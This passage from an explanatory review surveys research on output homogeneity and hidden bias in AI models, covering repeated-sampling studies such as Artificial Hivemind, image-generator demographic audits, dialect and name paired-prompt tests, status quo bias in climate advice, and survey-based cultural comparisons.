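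The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns exploration, or trying options whose quality is uncertain. They simulate people who choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people stop trying it and never discover that it is better. When several groups keep separate records, it is more likely that at least one group will keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better option more often than a single group with a shared record. Online platforms reduce the problem by deliberately showing some uncertain options, and so do users who ignore the recommendations.

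Their reply about exclusion depends on the number of jobs being fixed, as they acknowledge. Film awards are different because every jury can honour the same actor, so if all the juries used one ranking, fewer actors would win anything.

### How much agreement is too much?

Two models can agree often without sharing a flaw, so any claim of monoculture needs a baseline for how much agreement to expect. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if each model had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

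Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that results like these depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their results were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Even if the models err independently on every question, they will both be right or both be wrong on 70.5% of them, which is 12.5 points higher solely because the questions vary in difficulty.

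The same applies to wrong answers, because some are more tempting than others. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the data from Kim and colleagues with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each answer option is. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of AI models it turned slightly negative.

That doesn't prove that the models are independent. The difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a weakness, the analysis will classify the questions it affects as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost uncorrelated, but correlation emerged as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They recommend deciding in advance which causes of agreement the baseline should account for, and then checking whether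 the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

Ten rejections harm an applicant equally whether the systems share a flaw or the CV is hard to assess, but the baseline matters for choosing a remedy. Switching to a different model won't help if the same CVs are hard for every model to assess.

### What happens when a market responds

The hiring models cover a single round of decisions. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market over 30 days. Each day, 50 AI agents acting for companies with goods to ship chose among 20 carriers. The agents ran on commercial language models, mostly a small GPT model from OpenAI. Each carrier had a limited daily capacity and raised its prices when demand exceeded it.

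On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. The three most popular received 79% on average. Many shippers then had to use their second or third choice because the favourite was full, and its rising price put others off. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% when shippers chose at random. Average prices rose by about 80% in the process. Slower price changes delayed the fall in the favourite's share but didn't prevent it, so the capacity limit was mainly responsible for the fall.

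The platform's design also mattered. Agents using the GPT model concentrated their choices much more when they saw 20 carriers than when they saw ten or fewer, partly because more of them saw the favourite on a longer list. Agents using Anthropic's Claude model showed no such rise. When the platform displayed each carrier's remaining capacity, the top three carriers' final share fell from 46% to 29% in a comparison that included more runs, and the shippers' net benefit doubled. Dividing the shippers among models from three companies had no clear effect, because all three models favoured the same carrier at the start.

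In some runs under the ordinary rules, the concentration persisted, and the top three carriers still had more than 60% at the end, mainly because of which carriers happened to be in that market. The first-day figures are close to a worst case, as Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge, because all the agents used the same prompt template, while real companies would write their own instructions.

### From hiring to stories and pictures

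The theory applies most directly when a language model makes or informs a decision, such as scoring CVs or choosing manuscripts for a publisher. It applies less directly to stories and pictures, which differ from such decisions in several ways.

A shared hiring algorithm with fixed scores gives an applicant the same result everywhere, while ten people who ask a text model for a story about a nurse get ten separately generated stories. If 2% of the stories have a male nurse, as in Rios-Sialer's test, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the ten will have one. Over a million stories, though, the share will still be very close to 2%.

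Stories also lack the true values that let Kleinberg and Raghavan say a firm hired the wrong person. Bommasani and colleagues' formula still works if someone first defines what counts as a failure, such as a demeaning answer, but that requires the kind of value judgement that hiring models take as given. The baseline is harder to set too, because, according to Jo and colleagues, it remains unclear what independence should look like for free-form text.

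The best reply to the charge of exclusion in hiring doesn't apply to stories. The number of jobs is fixed, so a job that one applicant loses goes to another, but no share of stories is reserved for male nurses or same-sex couples. Stories are more like the film awards, where the same choice can win every time.

Capacity limits pushed users toward different choices in the freight market, but generated text has no such limits. A thousand students can use the same river metaphor without it running out or rising in price. Hedden and Raghavan point out, however, that people who use generative AI to compete have a reason to differ from their rivals. That may influence a novelist or an advertising agency, who can see what competitors publish, but it is unlikely to influence someone writing a private email, who never sees the other emails the model has written.

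The case for independent sources does apply to AI models. Suppose a class is split evenly among four models instead of using one, and each model produces a different metaphor 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. Every model is as narrow as before, but all four metaphors are equally common across the class. The chance that two students get the same metaphor falls from 52% to 25%. If all four models favour the same metaphor, the chance stays at 52%, so the benefit of having several companies' models depends on how much their defaults differ.

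## What models produce when asked the same thing many times

Splitting a class among four models helps only if the models have different defaults. To find out whether they do, researchers send each model the same underspecified prompt dozens or hundreds of times and then count or compare the answers. They can then estimate each model's distribution of answers to that prompt and how much the distributions overlap.

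Sampling settings affect how much the answers vary. At a temperature of 1, the software picks tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures concentrate the picks on the most likely tokens, and higher ones spread them out. Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. At 0.9, the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Several of the studies below used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, so the software discarded some of the rarer wordings before anyone compared the answers.

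### The same river from many models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. The researchers selected 26,070 short English requests with no single right answer from logs of real conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. They used only 100 of these for repeated sampling, collecting 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail.

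The researchers converted each answer into an embedding and averaged the cosine similarity between all pairs of answers that a model gave to the same request. This average was above 0.8 for 79% of model-request combinations. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, were about as similar to those from OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to those from Qwen-Max, another Chinese model (0.82).

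Some answers matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two Qwen models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Those models come from the same company, so the match may not be very surprising. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when describing a range of phone cases, which is harder to explain.

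The study's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the answers from 25 models formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* by having a language model record what each answer compared time to. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, a different set from the one in the plot, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also collected 750 new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% used a river.

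The plot therefore misleadingly showed two main ideas, when there was one very common idea and many rare ones. The answers were still repetitive, since 85.1% of the 617 new answers that gave only one metaphor, rather than several, used a river. Two of those 617 picked at random would both use a river about 72% of the time.

Results for time alone would exaggerate how often models repeat themselves, however. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eleven other subjects, including love, food and the Internet, and answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve on most of their measures.

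### How similar is too similar?

A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that randomly paired answers from their whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2. But most of those pairs answered different requests. One answer might be a blurb about an invented religion, and the other might be about doubling the oxygen in the air. Two people's answers to the same question would also score far higher. The October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the figure as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

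For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model label the answers. The table compares their figures for different prompts and different ideas with those of Jiang and colleagues, all from the same embedding model.

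| Answers compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 (median) |
| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 (median) |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 (average for each pair of models) |
| Same prompt, same model | average above 0.8 in 79% of cases |

Most of the rise from 0.11 to 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same question, but that doesn't explain all of the repetition. Of the pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs among the answers Jiang and colleagues collected, even though their sampling settings were meant to increase variety.

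The overlap between models is also only partial. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and found the 50 most alike, which came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct style and ideas, all 50 answers would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were interchangeable, the 50 would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so using several models should still add some variety.

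These figures don't show that models are less varied than people, who might use the river just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check by collecting answers to three prompts from people online, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Models compared with people

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares models with people on three standard tests of creativity. In the first, the person or model lists unusual uses for an object, such as a fork. In the second, they start from a word and write down the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 times. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The answers are short and in a fixed format, which makes it easier to separate similar ideas from similar writing styles.

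Wenger and Kenett tested 22 models and 102 people. Their main comparison used only seven of the models, each from a different company, because models from the same company may resemble each other. The researchers scored an answer's originality by how far its meaning was from the starting point or, in the last test, by how far apart its ten words were in meaning. They measured variety by the average distance between different people's answers, or between different models' answers.

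| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Variety: models | Variety: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two of the three tests and lower on the third. On all three, the models' answers were much more alike than people's.

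Format explains part of the difference. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the gap in variety on that test halved, with models scoring 0.708 and people 0.850. The human participants took the tests online and might have used chatbots, which would have made people look less varied than they are. Earlier tests, which people took in person before chatbots were common, gave broadly similar results.

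Choosing models from different companies made almost no difference to variety. On a longer version of the unusual-uses test, the seven unrelated models had an average variety of 0.445, compared with 0.441 for five models from Meta's Llama family. The test could easily have missed a real difference, though, because seven models make only 21 pairs, while 102 people make 5,151. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is better evidence about models of that time than about current ones.

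### Variety in factual answers

Repetition matters differently when people use a model to learn about a subject. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted the different factual claims that 27 models made about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They used 200 request templates for each topic, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, so their results depend less on any single wording.

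The study, led from the University of Copenhagen, collected 1.7 million answers. A language model split these into 70 million claims, and other software grouped claims that implied each other. Wright and colleagues then calculated the effective number of claims for each topic, based on Shannon entropy.

Wright and colleagues cut their samples down until each covered about the same share of its source's range. Equal-sized samples would have made the comparison unfair, because a sample misses more of the rare claims when the source is more varied. They estimated each sample's coverage from how many of its claims appeared only once, since a large number of these suggests that many other claims are still missing.

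Variety had risen since late 2022 in every family of models except Qwen. The most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had an average effective number of 2,621 claims per topic. For comparison, Wright and colleagues took up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic, which gave 3,110. The search figure is a minimum because the search samples often had lower coverage than the model samples.

Search was therefore at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less varied. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly gives the second figure as 18.7%. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later models may have narrowed or closed the gap.

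Newer models can mention more facts about democracy, but this rise in factual variety doesn't seem to extend to metaphors, and they still compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from 2025 and 2026, and answers from the same model still had an average similarity of about 0.8, much as Jiang and colleagues had found.

Giving a model search results raised its effective number of claims by about 70% on average. The gain was larger for topics about the United States than for those about many other countries, probably because the researchers ran the searches from the United States. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same claims more often.

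More claims are not always better, because the measure counts false and irrelevant claims along with true ones. Some of the small models' extra variety could therefore be mistakes. The comparison with search also depends on people reading widely. Someone who opens only the top result sees far fewer claims than 40 pages contain, and may learn less than they would from one chatbot answer.

A total also can't show which claims are missing. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied this in *Narrowing the Horizon*, using solutions to climate change. They asked models for the best or most promising solution, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. They then compared finished models with earlier versions that had not gone through post-training. The comparison shows which topics post-training makes more or less common, but not whether the earlier versions covered a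 reasonable range.

### Pictures of "a person"

Researchers can count visible features in pictures instead of comparing embeddings. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri generated 400 images per prompt with each model, 3,200 in all, and used the program DeepFace to estimate the race, gender and age of each face.

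DeepFace classified 96.4% of the faces as white, and the share was almost the same for both models. It classified none of Gemini's 1,600 faces as Black or Asian. By the rule of three, the true rate of such classifications for this mix of prompts is probably below 0.2%. The faces also tended to look young, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

Gemini's faces were 93.7% women, while GPT's were 70.6% men. Combining the two gives 61.5% women, a fairly mild imbalance that doesn't reflect either model's output.

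GPT's result also depended heavily on the wording:

| Prompt | Women: GPT | Women: Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

An audit that used only "someone" would have concluded that GPT favours women. Four hundred images are plenty to measure the default for one prompt, but they can't show how a model responds to other wordings that seem to mean the same thing. The word "photorealistic" appeared in every prompt and may also have affected the results.

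Balestri treats the DeepFace labels as consistent proxies, not as facts about the people shown, who don't exist. The program classifies faces by appearance and assigns even ambiguous ones to one of its categories. It has only two gender categories, so the audit could not have detected a non-binary person.

These problems are unlikely to explain the figure for white faces. If human viewers would call only half the faces white, DeepFace would have to label about 93% of the other half white as well to reach 96.4%. Errors matter more for small groups, such as the 38 GPT faces it classified as Black, because a few dozen mistakes could double that number or remove most of it.

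Balestri also measured skin tone directly from the pixels, after adjusting for lighting. Nearly 90% of GPT's faces fell into the two lightest of the six categories on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. Gemini's faces had a wider range of skin tones, a difference DeepFace missed when it labelled about the same share of each model's faces white. However, Gemini often gave women blush and warm make-up, which may have made their skin register as darker in these measurements.

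### When one model's output becomes another's prompt

All these experiments stop after one answer. In some automated systems, one model's output becomes the next model's input, so defaults can build up. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested this in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, using a loop of two models. Stable Diffusion XL generated an image from a text prompt, and LLaVA wrote a caption for it of up to 50 words. The caption became the prompt for the next image.

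The experiment started from 100 prompts chosen to be as different as possible and ran each at seven temperatures, making 700 loops of 100 rounds each. One loop began with a prime minister studying documents about a peace deal, moved to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Most of the change happened early, and the amount of change per round had levelled off after about 20 rounds.

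By the end, the images fell into about 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, city streets at night, Gothic cathedrals and grand interiors. Raising the temperature made the captions vary more from round to round but led to the same kinds of scene. The loops also ended in groups of similar images when Hintze and colleagues tried 16 combinations of four image generators and four captioning models.

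The likely cause is that each caption loses detail. Fifty words can't describe everything in a picture, so the image generator has to fill in the rest with defaults. The next caption describes some of those defaults as if they had been part of the original request, and after enough rounds little of the first scene remains.

The number 12 is approximate. The researchers chose it with a statistical rule of thumb, and the same rule gave more groups when they analysed most of the temperatures separately. Some of the groups are broad, such as sports and action scenes, so the images are less alike than the paper's phrase "nearly identical" suggests. The study used older models that anyone can download, and longer captions might have preserved more of each scene.

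Hintze and colleagues compare the loops to experiments from the 1930s in which people passed stories along a chain from memory. Those stories also drifted towards what was familiar to the people retelling them. But Hintze's team did not test people on the same task as the models, so it is unclear whether people would have lost as much variety.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that a similar loop changed less after the first round. From the second round on, the similarity between each image and the one before it was usually above 0.75. This shows that loops can settle quickly, but it doesn't show that loops with different starting points end up with the same scenes.

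### Bare prompts and real requests

People rarely send a chatbot a bare prompt such as "Write a metaphor about time". They may add a draft, a purpose or several earlier messages. Jiang and colleagues used real users' requests, but only those of 15 to 200 characters from conversations with a single request. Their results therefore provide little evidence about long conversations, where the extra context might make answers more varied.

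Changing the instructions helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their metaphor prompts, including one that described the model as a poet known for startling images. With the most effective wordings, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The language model that labelled the ideas failed to classify about 40% of these answers, twice as many as before, so both results are uncertain.

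When Wenger and Kenett told models to be as original and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the top score, variety on the unusual-uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal raised variety slightly, to 0.492. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly reports that more detailed briefs made individual ideas more novel, but that ideas from different models remained alike and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

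Wenger and Kenett gave every model the same extra instruction, whereas real users each add something different. A thousand people who ask for a wedding speech will supply different names and stories, so their speeches will probably be less similar on average. The parts that nobody specified, such as the opening joke or the closing toast, could still be the same in most of them. A similarity score for the whole speech could hide this, because it would mostly reflect the details users supplied.

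## Stereotypes revealed by changing one detail of a request

The details a user supplies can also influence the parts of an answer that the user left open. A model that writes a CV for Allison Baker has to fill in her age and work history, and it might give Matthew Owens different ones. Researchers measure such effects with a paired-prompt test, in which they compare the answers to two requests that differ in one detail, such as a name, a country, a dialect or the description of a policy. Because the requests are otherwise identical, a consistent difference between the answers must come from that detail. OpenAI has run this kind of test by swapping names in requests from real ChatGPT users.

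The design comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers identical job applications under different names. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, notes that applicants with minority names got fewer callbacks in such experiments. Those researchers needed many employers because an employer would notice the same application arriving repeatedly, whereas a model can answer the same request hundreds of times without remembering the earlier ones.

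A test that changes only the name in a request has to repeat each version many times. The model's answers vary randomly, so a difference between one CV for Allison Baker and one for Matthew Owens could be chance. The test also needs several names for each group. Generating more CVs for Allison Baker would give a more precise estimate of that name's effect, but it wouldn't show whether other women's names have the same effect.

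### Younger women and more experienced men

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports a large test of this kind, run in June 2024 on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers asked the model to write CVs for 54 occupations, including astronaut, bookkeeper and social worker. They used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and the age each name suggests. They collected nearly 40,000 CVs: 20 for each combination of name and occupation (34,560 in all), and about 5,000 for applicants they did not name.

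Each request for a CV asked for a date of birth, a graduation date and years of relevant experience without specifying any of them. On average, the model made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names. The women had also graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of experience. The women were younger than unnamed applicants, and the men were older.

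No single CV would reveal this 1.6-year age gap, because a 34-year-old graphic designer is believable under any name. Comparing one woman's CV with one man's would hardly help. The published test statistic implies that ages vary by about 7 years around the average for the occupation. If they follow a bell curve, the man would be older about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the model treated both alike. Detecting the gap with 80% power would take about 320 CVs for each gender.

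US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work, and occupations with more women did not have a significantly lower median age in any year from 2011 to 2023. But the data don't give ages by gender within each occupation, so Guilbeault and colleagues could not rule out age gaps in particular jobs, such as female chief executives being younger than male ones.

The researchers then had the same model score every CV from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. Young men scored lower than young women, as Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* also reports. The differences were small. Each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years, and the fitted scores were all in the mid-to-high 90s. With so many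 applicants scoring almost the same, one point could still decide who makes a shortlist.

In the scoring stage, the model rated CVs that it had already written differently for men and women, so this was not a clean paired test. The analysis adjusted for occupation and name but not for everything else in the text. It therefore can't show how the model would score the same CV under two names.

### From online pictures to people's beliefs

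Guilbeault and colleagues also looked for the age gap in almost 1.4 million online pictures and videos from YouTube, Flickr, Wikipedia, Google and IMDb. In the largest set, 657,035 Google images of people in 3,495 occupations and social roles, human coders judged the women to be younger than the men. Because make-up or image filters could have misled the coders, the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Those ages are reliable, but celebrities are not typical workers. In Google Images, men were more likely to look older than women in occupations with higher status and pay, though these correlations were only about 0.1.

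To check text, the researchers examined nine language models, mostly older systems such as Word2Vec, BERT and GPT-2. They measured associations between words rather than answers to requests. For each of 3,495 occupations and roles, they calculated whether the model's internal representation was closer to female or male wording, and to young or old wording. In GPT-2 Large, the two measures had a correlation of 0.87, with "intern" towards the young and female end and "chairman of the board" towards the old and male end. The age gap therefore appears in text as well as pictures, and a chatbot could have learned it from text, but these results don't link GPT-4o mini's CVs to any particular training data.

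Researchers tested whether pictures also affect what people believe. They recruited 500 Americans, of whom 459 finished. Participants were randomly assigned to search Google Images either for occupations or for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, and to upload what they found. Both groups estimated the average age of people in 22 occupations. Compared with the group that searched for unrelated things, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher.

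Those figures imply a gap of about 2.4 years between the two kinds of picture. The paper also gives a gap of 5.46 years, and its main text doesn't explain the difference. A bigger problem is that participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already thinks of dressmakers as young women may pick a picture of one, and the belief would then have influenced the choice of picture.

A further comparison partly addresses this. People who had seen no pictures of occupations already gave ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought of as female. Among people who had searched for occupations, this gap was 0.84 years wider. The extra 0.84 years is a more cautious estimate of the pictures' effect, though it still depends on pictures that participants selected. Participants gave their estimates right after each search, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts. It also used search results,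 and AI-generated pictures might have a larger or smaller effect.

The group that saw no pictures of occupations also recommended hiring older people for jobs it associated with men, with a correlation of 0.58, so people already had this preference without seeing the pictures.

### The same message in two dialects

A person's way of writing can signal race even when nobody mentions it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched-guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge recordings of speakers in different dialects or languages. The researchers gave language models tweets in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and measured which traits the models associated with each writer. The models linked AAVE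 more strongly with negative traits such as "dirty" and "lazy". Increasing model size and training on human feedback did little to reduce the effect.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three later models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, with five runs per tweet. The AAVE versions still got worse ratings overall. The gap was larger when a model saw both versions together, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects, though results for other Llama models were less consistent. Employers compare applicants, so a test that rates each text alone may understate the bias in a real hiring system.

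The same preference appears in reward models, which score answers during post-training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models often gave texts in African American Language lower scores than matching texts in mainstream white English.

Between January and March 2026, Törnberg tested the effects of both dialects and names on 19 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. The models read short self-introductions and answered yes-or-no questions about the writers. Only the first name changed in the name test, while the grammar changed throughout in the dialect test. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

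| Question | Black name instead of white name | AAVE instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone? | −0.9 | −77.4 |

Anyone who tested the models only by changing names and asking who was hireable would have concluded that they favour Black applicants. Törnberg suspects that developers trained their models to avoid the best-known form of hiring discrimination, which is based on names, and overcorrected. The study did not test that explanation, but the reversal shows that a model can pass a familiar test and still do badly on a closely related one.

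The dialect figures come from only 15 pairs of introductions. Törnberg produced the AAVE versions by applying a list of grammatical features wherever they fitted, which may have made the dialect stronger than in most people's ordinary writing. The penalty could therefore be larger or smaller for real applicants, but all 19 models rated the AAVE versions lower on hireability, education and professional tone.

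The evidence on names is weaker. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the gap averaged 1.2 points and was statistically significant in only one model. The agreement between models adds less evidence than 18 independent results would, because they all judged the same names and texts and may have learned from similar data.

Names also signal age and social class. Törnberg's software picked names that were distinctive of each group but didn't match them by generation. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable as well as Tamika and Shaniqua, while the white women's names include both Peggy and Madison. A model that rates Hattie as less ambitious might be responding to her apparent age. The Arab men's names also include Rajesh, which is Indian.

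Guilbeault and colleagues avoided much of this problem by matching names for perceived age. They also had the model choose each applicant's name and gender, and the men were still 1.3 years older than the women. Neither study matched names by class. Tamika gets the same treatment whichever signal the model responds to, but a researcher can't attribute the whole effect to race without ruling out the other signals.

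### Existing policies and new ones

Some hidden assumptions don't concern social groups. Wynes, Shah and Milardović (2026), in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, tested whether chatbots favour whatever is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one dilemma from the study, in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against requiring the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

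The 24 basic dilemmas combined four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. The researchers ran each one with the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once with a new policy and once with an existing one. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 answers. Each chatbot got each prompt only once, but the hundred versions of each dilemma served much the same purpose as repeated sampling.

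The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy already existed and 34% when it was new. Someone who asked only one version would get advice that sounded reasonable and could not tell that the other version tends to produce the opposite. The choice of chatbot explained only 6.2% of the variation, so asking a second chatbot would seldom help.

ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times as high for existing policies as for new ones. Odds are the share of answers in favour divided by the share not in favour, so 70% support for existing policies and 34% for new ones give odds of 2.33 and 0.52, a ratio of about 4.5. The larger figure may come from a statistical model that allows for differences between dilemmas, which usually raises the ratio. Either way, a ratio of odds is not a ratio of frequencies, and the chatbots supported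 existing policies about twice as often as new ones.

Part of the effect could come from the wording of the question. Cheung, Maier and colleagues found that models giving moral advice tend to answer "no" however a question is phrased. 404 Media reports that switching between "yes" and "no" phrasings of the same choice moved four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for people. In the wind turbine example, a chatbot that tended to answer "no" would do so both when asked about introducing the pause and when asked about repealing it, so it would seem to favour the status quo. Using two phrasings cancels this out only if "yes" means keeping the policy in one and ending it in the other.

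PsyPost also reports that the models in the moral study preferred inaction more strongly than people do, which is close to preferring the status quo. The problem extends beyond policy questions to images, where GPT produced very different shares of women for "someone" and "a human being". A paired test with a single wording may therefore measure a quirk of that wording. Testing many wordings, and reversing the question in half of them, makes this less likely.

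Advice about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the status quo effect. People also have this bias. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large Irish sample rated a town layout designed for walking and cycling lower when it was described as planned than when it was described as already in place, although the descriptions were otherwise identical.

### Differences that may be justified

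A detail that changes the answer in a paired test may be a good reason for the change. For example, people may have adapted to an existing policy, and repealing it has drawbacks, so a careful adviser could reasonably give the policy some extra weight. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes accepts that favouring the status quo may be good for things like proven medical advice. But he objects that current habits produce high emissions, so the same caution in climate advice slows changes he considers necessary.

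The dialect results include judgements of both kinds. An employer might want to know whether a cover letter follows the conventions of formal English, and in that case a model that responds to AAVE grammar is answering the question. Törnberg replies that AAVE is a fully rule-governed variety and that there is no linguistic reason to call it less professional. More sampling won't settle that dispute, because it is about what "professional" should mean. No such defence is available for other questions, such as the one about prison. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, answered "yes" to that question for 22% of the introductions in AAVE and for none of the same introductions in standard English.

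## How models represent different cultures

Comparing a model's answers about two groups can show that it treats them differently, but checking whether either answer fits the people it describes requires outside evidence. Some researchers compare a model's answers to survey questions with those of people in many countries. This method covers much of the world cheaply but reduces a culture to multiple-choice answers. Other researchers ask people from a region to judge what a model writes about it. These judges can spot a wrong festival or an implausible name, but a study needs many of them to cover even one country.

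### From survey answers to a distance

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They put the questions to an Anthropic model and compared the probability it gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose that option.

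One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. For each option, let p be the model's probability, q the country's share and m the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon distance is then:

distance = √[½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)], summed over the options

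The distance is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If everyone else chose democracy, the model's distance is 0.45 from the United States and 0.78 from Russia. Subtracting these distances from 1 gives similarities of 0.55 and 0.22, and each country's score is its average similarity over all the questions. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak that language.

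*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used only ten questions, on subjects such as happiness, God, abortion and trust in other people. Political scientists use them to draw the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

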